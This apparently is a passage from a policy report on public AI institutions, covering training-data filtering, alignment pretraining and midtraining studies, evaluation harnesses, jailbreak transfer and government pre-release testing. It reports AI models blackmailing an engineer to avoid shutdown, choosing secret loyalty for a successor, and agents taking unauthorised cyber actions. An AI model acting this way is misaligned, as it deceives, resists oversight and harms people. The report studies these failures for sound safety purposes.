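Filtering seems much less effective at preventing harmful behaviour than at limiting dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for toxic and other harmful content. These models weren't consistently harder to corrupt through fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because dangerous biology depends on precise facts from a small number of documents, while a model needs no special facts to be abusive or to try to help with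 a crime. It may even need to see bad behaviour to learn to avoid it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether models behave worse because their training data contains so much text about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, partly on Isambard, a public supercomputer in Bristol. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

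The team then gave the models two-way choices. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. This table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any post-training:

| Training text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
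| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing discussion of AI. The second column is better evidence because the synthetic documents described situations very like the first group of questions, so the model could have scored well on those just by remembering the documents. When every model had the same post-training and was instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Most of the benefit remained even when the team added the documents only in the last 1% of training, so a public project could try this on an existing model. Scores on general tests fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

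Oddly, the model trained on extra stories about bad AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that developers can train against bad behaviour more easily if the model has a clear concept of it. If so, a public developer would gain little by filtering such stories out of its corpus.

Choosing between two written answers is very different from doing real work, but these models were too small for more demanding tests. Anthropic tested larger models in fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65%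 to 19%.

When the team trained a model on about 10,000 dilemmas like those in the test, with responses in which the AI resisted temptation, bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons. The team got as large an improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user has an ethical problem and Claude gives advice, although these conversations looked quite unlike the test. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but still misbehaved fairly often in very different situations.

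This is good news for projects that can't afford huge datasets. They could base similar documents and advice on a published charter, such as the one for Apertus. But Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, whereas anyone can train an open model further.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), which had some funding from the UK AI Security Institute, studied the effect of further training after midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. It used models with up to 110 billion parameters and an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models were trained on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest. When the fair choice and the cheapest choice later differed, one of these models followed the charter 90%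 of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before.

A business that fine-tunes a public model on its own records could easily include a few hundred examples that conflict with the model's charter, without meaning any harm. It might not notice that the model's behaviour had changed if it only asked the model about its values. Tice and colleagues found that the effect of their pretraining documents survived some harmless further training, so not all fine-tuning undoes it. But carefully chosen pretraining documents will probably not be much of an obstacle to an attacker who wants to remove good behaviour.

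The same team tested whether a model would follow rules it had read about but never practised. Reading the charter raised the largest model's score on such rules from 19% to 53%, but a smaller model's only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the team replaced the documents' worked examples of those rules with general descriptions. A developer who publishes a charter therefore can't assume the model will follow every clause just because it has read them all.

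Other results conflict. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a follow-up to the work of Tice and colleagues, found that the effects tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason, according to a summary by Baines and colleagues. The companies' data and training methods differ in ways that outsiders can't fully see. Tice and colleagues released their models, synthetic documents and tests, so other researchers can at least find out which details matter to those results.

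### What to publish about a filter

Outsiders sometimes find harmful material that a developer's own filter missed. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-5B, a list of links to nearly 6 billion captioned images. Developers used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained more than 3,000 links to suspected child-abuse images, and further checks confirmed about a thousand of them. He could search for them because the list was public. LAION withdrew the dataset, and in August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection groups. Nobody could recall the models that developers had already trained on the original.

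Publishing a cleaned dataset reveals what was removed to anyone who has the original. Comparing the two versions of LAION-5B helps honest users clean their copies, but it also narrows the search for people who want the illegal images. Similarly, if a public body names its source text corpus and publishes the filtered version, anyone can compare the two and collect the documents judged too dangerous for a model.

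O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but held back the documents they had removed. This was sensible but may not achieve much, because the source corpus is public and anyone can run similar code on it. The removed documents would also be a poor guide for an attacker, since most of the roughly 35 million are harmless. Releasing the classifier's scores would be more dangerous, because an attacker could use them to find the most relevant documents.

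A public body should therefore keep those scores and the list of removed documents private, and give them to a national safety institute or weapons laboratory that can check them. It can safely publish other information that readers need, including what the filter was meant to remove, who decided that, and how much it removed from each source and language. Readers also need the filter's error rates on a random sample of the real corpus, checked by people, because a filter can look much more accurate on a test set in which a third of the documents are hazardous. Examples of harmless documents that the filter removed would let doctors and biologists object.

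The body should also report how it attacked the finished model and at what point the attack succeeded. Several companies have said that they filter their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how well the filter worked. A public project could publish much more detail without revealing anything dangerous.

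Whether to publish the word list is harder to decide. Publishing it would let outsiders spot terms that shouldn't be there, but would also help someone write a dangerous page that avoids the listed terms. The sample of 100 terms in *Deep Ignorance* is a reasonable compromise, and it was enough to reveal the vaccine problem.

### Testing filters on larger models

The model in *Deep Ignorance* is about a tenth the size of the larger Apertus model. Training it took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/300 of the number used for the 70B version of Apertus 1.5. The small studies can't rule out that a larger model might relearn a subject from less material or work out missing facts from ordinary biology.

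The most direct test would be to train two large models from scratch on the same text, filtered for only one of them. A model that started from existing weights, as Apertus 1.5 did, might already have learned the filtered material. Since training a second 70B model for comparison would be very expensive, a public project could filter the training data for its next large model and train filtered and unfiltered pairs at several smaller sizes. If restoring the filtered knowledge took steadily more effort as model size increased, that would suggest it would also be hard to restore in the large model.

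Skilled attackers should then get a fixed budget and a few weeks to restore the dangerous knowledge, in any language and by any method. A government laboratory could run this test in private with hazardous material, since substitutes such as medicine and harmless biology may be easier or harder to relearn. If the attackers succeed for a few hundred euros, the filter does little more than delay misuse. If they need months of expert work, the filter would stop many amateurs, though probably not a state.

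The testers should also give people without specialist training a realistic but harmless laboratory planning task. One group would have only web search, another would have search and the filtered model, and a third would have search and the unfiltered model. If the group with the filtered model did no better than the group with only search, while the group with the unfiltered model did much better, the filter would be providing meaningful protection, even though users can give the model whatever they find. If both groups with a model did equally well, search would have made up for the missing knowledge, and the public body would need another defence before releasing the weights.

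## Whether public tools and research change commercial models

Most people use models made by companies, so safety methods that public researchers develop will protect few people if only public models use them. Public work can influence company models through shared testing software, published training methods, or government testers who examine a model before release. The clearest changes so far have come from government testers, who have found weaknesses that companies then fixed. Companies have also adopted methods that researchers first tried on small open models, but the best example is a method that also made training cheaper.

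### The main shared tools

Most shared safety tools are programs that put questions to a model and score its answers. Governments and universities pay for some of them. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) funds and runs Inspect. Companies help pay for several others.

| Tool | What it does | Who runs it | Who pays | Users or intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation harness | Runs standard benchmarks | EleutherAI and volunteers | Grants and donations | Model developers, including the Apertus team |
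| Inspect | Runs and scores tests of models and agents | AISI and outside contributors | UK government | Governments and independent evaluators |
| Project Moonshot | Combines benchmarks with manual attacks on a model | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Singapore's government and member companies | Businesses that build on language models |
| COMPL-AI | Links the EU AI Act to benchmarks | ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI | The same three | Developers preparing for the Act |
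| AILuminate | Grades chatbots on hidden prompts | MLCommons, an industry consortium | Mainly member companies | Developers and business customers |
| ROOST | Helps platforms find and review harmful posts | A non-profit of the same name | Foundations and technology companies | Online platforms |
| Four-layer audit | Tests chatbots that answer from documents | EPFL and the UN's computing centre | Partly the Canton of Geneva | UN and other public bodies |

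EleutherAI's harness presents each benchmark's questions to every model in the same way. This is useful because a small difference in wording, or in how the software extracts an answer, can change a score by several points. Hugging Face used the harness for its leaderboard of open models until 2025, and the code that Xu and colleagues released with Apertus 1.5 includes a version of it.

Inspect can also test agents, which need an isolated environment (a sandbox) where their commands can't damage anything. According to AISI, more than 240 people have contributed to the main code, and a companion collection contains over 200 ready-made tests.

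COMPL-AI turns the broad principles of the AI Act into 12 technical requirements and matches them with 27 benchmarks. The scores may help a developer find gaps, but a good score isn't proof of compliance, which only regulators and courts can decide.

AILuminate is harder to cheat on than a public benchmark. insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) reports that it has more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories, and that developers saw neither the prompts nor the model that marks the answers. In the first results, only OLMo, which Ai2 had released for research, received the lowest grade. Models from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft did much better.

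These tools are less helpful to an organisation that works in a small language or a specialised field. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* describes SimpleAudit, a tool that the Norwegian institute's researchers developed with a colleague from Norway's health directorate. It compares the safety of several models on a task that has no benchmark. A hospital or ministry can run it on its own computers, so sensitive data stays on site.

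### How a set of questions becomes a score

The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC) built a chatbot on Apertus that answers questions using World Bank documents. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compared the chatbot, before its public release, with the same system running on OpenAI's GPT-5. One test used 320 harmful requests from HarmBench: 159 plain requests, 81 with supporting text and 80 for copyrighted material.

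The software loads the requests and sends each one to both systems. Each system searches the World Bank documents, adds the passages it finds to the request and passes everything to its model. The software stores the 640 answers, and another model, the judge, checks whether each one gives the harmful help requested.

The official HarmBench judge flagged seven of the Apertus system's 320 answers, an attack success rate of about 2.2%, and none of GPT-5's. With so few requests, the true rate for Apertus could plausibly be between 1.1% and 4.5%.

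The team used 733 harmful requests from three benchmarks, which makes 1,466 answers from the two systems. A person who spent two minutes on each answer would need about 49 hours to read them all, and would have to start again whenever the developers changed the chatbot. With a harness, rerunning the test takes a single command. AISI's documentation for Inspect shows how to run the same test on OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models by installing each company's software package and changing the model's name.

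But an automatic score can be badly wrong. The official judge failed on 152 of the Apertus system's answers (47.5%) because they were too long. The 2.2% figure in effect counts all of these as harmless. Of the 168 answers the judge did score, it rated seven as harmful, or about 4.2%. When the team instead used Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, which could assess every answer, the rate rose to 12.8% for Apertus and 0.3% for GPT-5.

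Dandapani and colleagues explain the problem and treat the second judge as the main one, but their abstract reports a gap of 2.19 percentage points between the two systems instead of 12.5. An official who read only the abstract would think the Apertus chatbot resisted attacks almost as well as GPT-5.

The audit also tests whether a chatbot makes things up, accepts false political claims, and declines questions that its documents can't answer. The Apertus system declined only 35% of trivia questions unrelated to the World Bank, while GPT-5 declined 86.5%. Testing the Apertus model outside the chatbot wouldn't have revealed this problem, because answering trivia is a fault only in a chatbot that is supposed to stick to its documents.

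Dandapani and colleagues call their evaluation independent, although one of them, Martin Jaggi, helps lead the Apertus project. The results are unflattering enough that his role probably didn't make the team lenient. EPFL (2026) hopes that other public bodies will adapt the audit. The audit could influence companies if those bodies refused to buy chatbots that did badly, but so far it has mainly shown a public buyer what it would give up by choosing a public model.

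### Keeping the tools working

HarmBench was released in 2024, and by 2026 its official judge could not process nearly half of one system's answers. Other tests go out of date in less obvious ways. AISI found that raising an agent's computation limit changes how capable it appears, so a test that keeps last year's limit could underestimate this year's model.

Evaluators who share one tool can also share the work of such repairs. The evaluator Apollo Research stopped maintaining its own framework after trying Inspect for three months. According to AISI, Apollo said that Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* also praises the developers for often answering complex questions within hours and adding many features by the next morning. That kind of support requires paid staff, and a research grant that ends when the software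 is published won't pay for them.

In June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook on the systems needed around a harness. It explains how to isolate untrusted code, record and control requests to company models, and run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. A new public institute could save a lot of time by copying these methods.

Relying on a shared tool can also spread errors. If Inspect misread certain answers, evaluators in several countries could all report the same wrong score and take their agreement as confirmation. Open code makes such an error easier to find. It would also let others maintain the tool if Britain stopped funding it, though they would need people who understood the code well enough.

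### Whether companies use public tools

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several national safety institutes, including the American one, use Inspect. AISI names other government institutions, Apollo Research and the evaluator METR as users, but no frontier developer. Apollo and METR both test company models, so Inspect can affect a company even if its own staff never run it.

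Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic released in 2025, is better evidence of direct use because Anthropic built it on Inspect, which British taxpayers paid for. In Petri, one model plays a user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another over several turns, and a third scores the conversation. Meridian Labs, founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, now hosts Petri. Anthropic researchers have since used the tool to choose training data for an early version of a Claude model.

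Companies also release safety tools, such as Petri. In 2023 OpenAI published its Evals software, and Meta released Llama Guard, a model that screens prompts and answers. In 2024 Microsoft released PyRIT, which automates attacks on models, and Google released ShieldGemma, another screening model. In 2025 OpenAI worked with ROOST on gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies content using rules the user writes.

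This counts against the simplest public-goods argument, that nobody will build such tools unless the state pays. A company gains if outsiders improve its software or adopt its way of testing. It has much less reason to publish a test on which its own models do badly, or to maintain one it has stopped using. Public money is probably better spent on such tests than on another general-purpose testing harness.

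Companies can use public tools without becoming more open. Longpre and colleagues found that in 2025, for the first time, open-weight models without disclosed training data had more downloads than models that met the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

### A method that moved from small models to large ones

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the main method behind the preference training of Apertus 1.5. Researchers at Stanford introduced it in 2023. Until then, developers usually trained a separate model to predict which answers people would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well with it. DPO skips the separate model and learns directly from pairs of answers. For a prompt *x* with a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻, training lowers

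−log σ( β × [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] ).

π is the probability the model now assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. At first both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves the probability of the worse one, the loss falls to about 0.63.

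The Stanford team tested DPO on models with up to about 6 billion parameters, including EleutherAI's GPT-J and Pythia. A year later Meta used it to train Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion. Open models from a non-profit had helped to establish a method that a large company adopted. But DPO was simpler and needed less computation than the method it replaced, and it can make a model more helpful as well as safer. A company has much less reason to adopt a method that only adds safety, particularly if it makes the product slower or more likely to refuse requests.

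Weaknesses in small open models can also carry over to commercial ones. In 2023 another group searched for strings of odd characters that made small open models comply with harmful requests, then added the same strings to requests for commercial models. The strings worked about half the time on GPT-4 but only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. The open models helped the researchers find a weakness in commercial models, but didn't reliably show how vulnerable any one of them was.

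### Ten failures in small open models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested more systematically whether fixes carry over. They had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, invented claims and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). They used Ai2's fully open Olmo 3 7B for two of the ten and open-weight models from companies for the rest.

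For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and read what the others had found. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score).

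A model that rose from 60% to 80% on a benchmark would have closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on three to five benchmarks. If a method closed half the gap on one of two benchmarks and none on the other, the mean would be √(0.5 × 0) = 0, so a method had to help on every benchmark to get a mean above zero.

The agents never saw the test questions, and the team hid one benchmark from them entirely. On that benchmark, the leading method improved on the original model for all ten failures. The improvement also held when the team used the selected methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But the gains didn't generalise when agents worked towards only one benchmark. This is a good reason for public funders to pay for several different tests of the same failure before expanding any one of them.

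Even so, the small models in the transfer test had at most 7 billion parameters, so the largest had no more than about 33 billion, which is probably far fewer than a frontier model has.

Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to commercial practice, in which they had Claude Sonnet 5 try to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version to 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

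The 65% may make the result look better than it is, because Sonnet chose its data by their scores on that kind of audit. Sonnet also searched for a new solution on the large model instead of reusing the fixes that other agents had found for small ones. The trial is good evidence that companies can use the same search process on a serious model, but it doesn't show how well a fix from a 2-billion-parameter model would work there.

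Published research seems to have helped the agents a good deal. In one comparison, agents without the survey of earlier work closed 20.7% of the sycophancy gap instead of 29.4%, though the team ran each version only once. For power seeking, 95% of the proposed methods used preference training, mostly DPO. For jailbreaks, the agents combined safety training with edits to a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity in a model that affects whether it refuses. Public research could therefore influence commercial models through agents that read it, even if few of the company's employees do.

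### What researchers can't learn from a weak model

A small model may seem safe only because it isn't capable enough to do harm. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, an agent has to complete a long series of steps, and GPT-5.5 was only the second model to finish one simulation. If a small model fails at the second step, researchers can't use it to test whether a safeguard would stop a stronger model at the twentieth.

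Some failures are also new in the most advanced models, or were so minor in weaker ones that nobody wrote a test for them. Chen and colleagues note that their agents can't reduce a failure that no benchmark measures. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and half-hour training runs with short tests are unlikely to reveal them. The team also didn't check whether its fixes would still work after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is now a large part of how companies train their models.

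A good method can also look weak when tested on a small model. Baines and colleagues found that reading a charter helped their largest model follow rules it had not practised, but helped a smaller model much less. A public team with only the smaller model might have abandoned the method.

Public researchers can use stronger models than the ones public bodies make. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. These models suit research that needs a capable model better than Apertus does, though Apertus and Olmo are better for questions about training data. Testers still need access to a company's system to find out whether its safeguards work.

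### Government testers and their terms

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both get this access through voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms.

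CAISI's agreements with companies allow it to test models before and after release, including in classified settings. The companies often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. But NIST describes the expected result as "voluntary product improvements", and a company may still release a model that does badly in the tests.

AISI publishes more about individual models. Its results from late 2025 and 2026 include these:

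| Published | Model | Finding or subject |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 | Tests for misaligned behaviour |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Significant improvement in multi-step cyberattack simulations |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Second model to complete one of these simulations |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested jointly with CAISI | Behind the leading closed American models on cyber tasks |
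| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | More unauthorised attacks through other people's software, in simulations, than earlier OpenAI models |

Public testers also look at languages that companies may neglect. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise to test how well models followed safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, with participants from Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea. Made-up or meaningless answers were more common in languages with less training text, such as Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili.

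### Whether a release changed as a result

Companies have fixed weaknesses that government testers found. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found a way for an attacker to take control of the computer that ChatGPT Agent was using, and that OpenAI had fixed the problem within one working day. AISI had sent the company more than a dozen reports on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Anthropic reported the same month that it had restructured a safeguard after government testers found a jailbreak, because blocking only that attack would not have stopped similar ones.

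These changes improved widely used products. But ChatGPT Agent was already on the market when it was tested, so the test didn't affect OpenAI's decision to release it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, which is more relevant to release decisions, though not all of those vulnerabilities were necessarily fixed.

Timing makes AISI's influence hard to judge from outside. It published its findings on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on 28 September 2026, about three and a half weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI may have known the results earlier, or AISI may have finished the test too late to influence the release.

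The strongest government action against a commercial model relied on legal power. In the summer of 2026, the US government banned exports of an earlier generation of Anthropic's Mythos after the Commerce Department raised concerns that people could bypass its guardrails. The government later restored access, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but that doesn't show that its tests prompted the ban.

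AISI has no such power and can't require companies to show it their models. Jones reports that in early September Anthropic released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI for the first time. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had examined them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says he is confident about future access but warns against assuming that any such arrangement is permanent.

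The American tests are more secure politically but less open. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported in August that the government had settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House official did not describe the measures or say how the government would report results. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Without it, outsiders cannot tell what result would lead officials to ask for a delay.

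Testing powerful models can cause harm. AISI disclosed in 2026 that during a routine cyber test, AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an attack through other people's software, and made its test environment more secure. A public tester needs strong containment as well as good tests, particularly when a company has removed the model's safeguards.

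Both institutes could make their effect on companies easier to measure without revealing how to attack a model. For each model, they could publish how many serious weaknesses they found before release, how many the company fixed, and how many of the fixes held up when they tested again. If they found ten and the company released the model with eight unfixed, the public would know that the tests had found serious weaknesses but the voluntary agreement hadn't got most of them fixed.

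## How money, speed and incentives limit public institutions

Public testers and model builders need the same processors and skilled staff as AI companies, which can pay far more for both. Public budgets are much too small to train frontier models but can cover open datasets, testing tools and many safety experiments. Supporters of public AI expect public bodies to have better reasons to be careful. The evidence is mixed, because companies sometimes hold back a model that fails their tests and public projects sometimes postpone safety work.

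### What a public computing budget can buy

Xu and colleagues report that Apertus 1.5 had an allocation of 9 million processor-hours. If renting a similar processor cost $2 to $3 an hour, the allocation would be worth $18 million to $27 million. The logged runs for continued pretraining used only about 2 million of those hours. The rest had to cover post-training, evaluation, small experiments, related projects and idle processor time.

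In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its stock market listing that it had committed to spend about 895.4 billion dollars, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the filing describes "substantially all" of this as related to computing and infrastructure. The sum is 33,000 to 50,000 times the estimate for Apertus.

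That ratio exaggerates the difference. The Apertus figure covers one finished project, while Anthropic's includes plans to 2045 and computers for serving customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a later amendment raised the total slightly, and that 70.7 billion dollars of it was due within a year of 30 September. Anthropic may never spend some of the rest. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the part that is conditional or carries a right to terminate at 213.8 billion dollars.

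Training costs are a fairer comparison. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training in 2025. This is about 150 to 230 times the Apertus figure, though Anthropic's spending covers a year's work on several models.

Anthropic's spending has also grown quickly since then. Sacra, an investment research site, puts its spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at 9.86 billion dollars, or about 107 million a day. At that rate, the company would spend the equivalent of the whole Apertus allocation in four to six hours.

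None of this means that useful safety research costs billions. Each model in *Deep Ignorance*, the study that filtered dangerous biology out of training data, took about 2.3 × 10²² operations. Xu and colleagues recorded speeds of up to 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on each processor for their 8B model. At that speed, one of the filtered models would take

2.3 × 10²² ÷ (3 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 21,000 processor-hours,

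or 43,000 to 64,000 dollars. The Apertus allocation could pay for more than 400 such models.

The computation needed for training rises steeply with model size. Training a 70B model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per processor that the team recorded in the longest stage of its 70B training, this would take nearly 7 million processor-hours. The allocation would be enough to train one such model, but not to train both a filtered and an unfiltered version for comparison. Public researchers can therefore run many experiments at the scale used in *Deep Ignorance*, but will have trouble checking whether the results hold for models ten times larger.

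### Working on a shared machine

A company can give its most important training run priority, but the Swiss team trained on Alps, a supercomputer that also serves other scientists. Midway through the project, another workload needed the entire machine for about two weeks, and the team trained at night and at weekends whenever it could reserve time.

Interruptions were common even outside those two weeks. The main stages of the 70B model's continued pretraining ran as 101 separate jobs over about 734 hours, averaging just over seven hours each. Some jobs ended because the reserved time ran out and others because something failed. Starting jobs, saving and loading the model, and stalls before failures made training about 30% slower overall than when it was running steadily.

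Company training runs break down too. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, on eight times as many processors as Apertus used, but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured lost time differently, but it suggests that engineering staff and control over the machine matter in addition to the number of processors.

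Projects that share a supercomputer can also cause problems for one another. To collect images for Apertus, the team's software contacted a huge number of websites, a few of which were on security blacklists. The software's repeated requests led internet providers to blacklist an address that other scientists on Alps also used. The team stopped collecting images until it had built better filters with the computing centre's security staff.

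These delays add to a release cycle that is already slow by commercial standards. Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026, nearly 11 months after version 1.0. By comparison, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 around the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November. A slow cycle is a serious problem for research on failures that appear only in the newest models, though it does little harm to a dataset of old books.

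### How far behind the models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days. He takes an open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The time between the two releases is the lag:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
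|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

A model's lag grows by a day every day after its release. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. Kimi scored 337 and Ergo 323, while Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368. Raschka points out that companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lag could be longer.

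Other measures give similar or slightly longer lags. Epoch AI's index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Training on the public questions may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

The gap can also change quickly. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's main index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

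None of the models in Raschka's comparison is fully open, and fully open models are further behind than those are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Image tests by Xu and colleagues allow a direct comparison with an open-weight model of the same size. MMMU has university-level questions with pictures, MathVista has visual maths problems, and the other two tests ask about scanned documents and infographics. The Apertus scores are for the version that reasons before it answers:

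| Test | Apertus 1.5 8B (fully open) | Molmo2 8B (fully open) | Qwen3-VL 8B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 52.2% | 52.6% | 53.9% |
| MathVista | 66.7% | 63.9% | 79.6% |
| DocVQA | 86.2% | 69.1% | 95.7% |
| InfoVQA | 56.4% | 53.6% | 83.6% |

The fully open models nearly match Alibaba's Qwen on MMMU but are far behind on infographics. They trail closed models by much more. OpenAI's GPT-4V already scored about 56% when Yue and colleagues introduced MMMU in November 2023, so by Raschka's method Apertus 1.5 was at least 32 months behind on this test when it came out. In August 2025, OpenAI reported 84% for GPT-5.

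One test can't reliably measure the overall lag, and this one puts Apertus at a disadvantage because it is a small model that couldn't handle images before version 1.5. But even if the test overstates the lag threefold, Apertus would still be nearly 11 months behind. No public project has built anything close to the "capstone model" that Sieker and colleagues want, which would be almost as capable as the best proprietary systems.

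Apertus does better on work that companies neglect. Bilingual judges who didn't know which model had written each text rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh spoken in eastern Switzerland. Apertus 8B scored 77.1 out of 100, EuroLLM 22B scored 3.5, and Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, scored 0. The judges came from the Apertus team and its contacts, but a difference that large is hard to explain by bias. On English to Dutch, where other developers have plenty of text, EuroLLM beat Apertus by 85.0 to 73.8.

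### Costs after training

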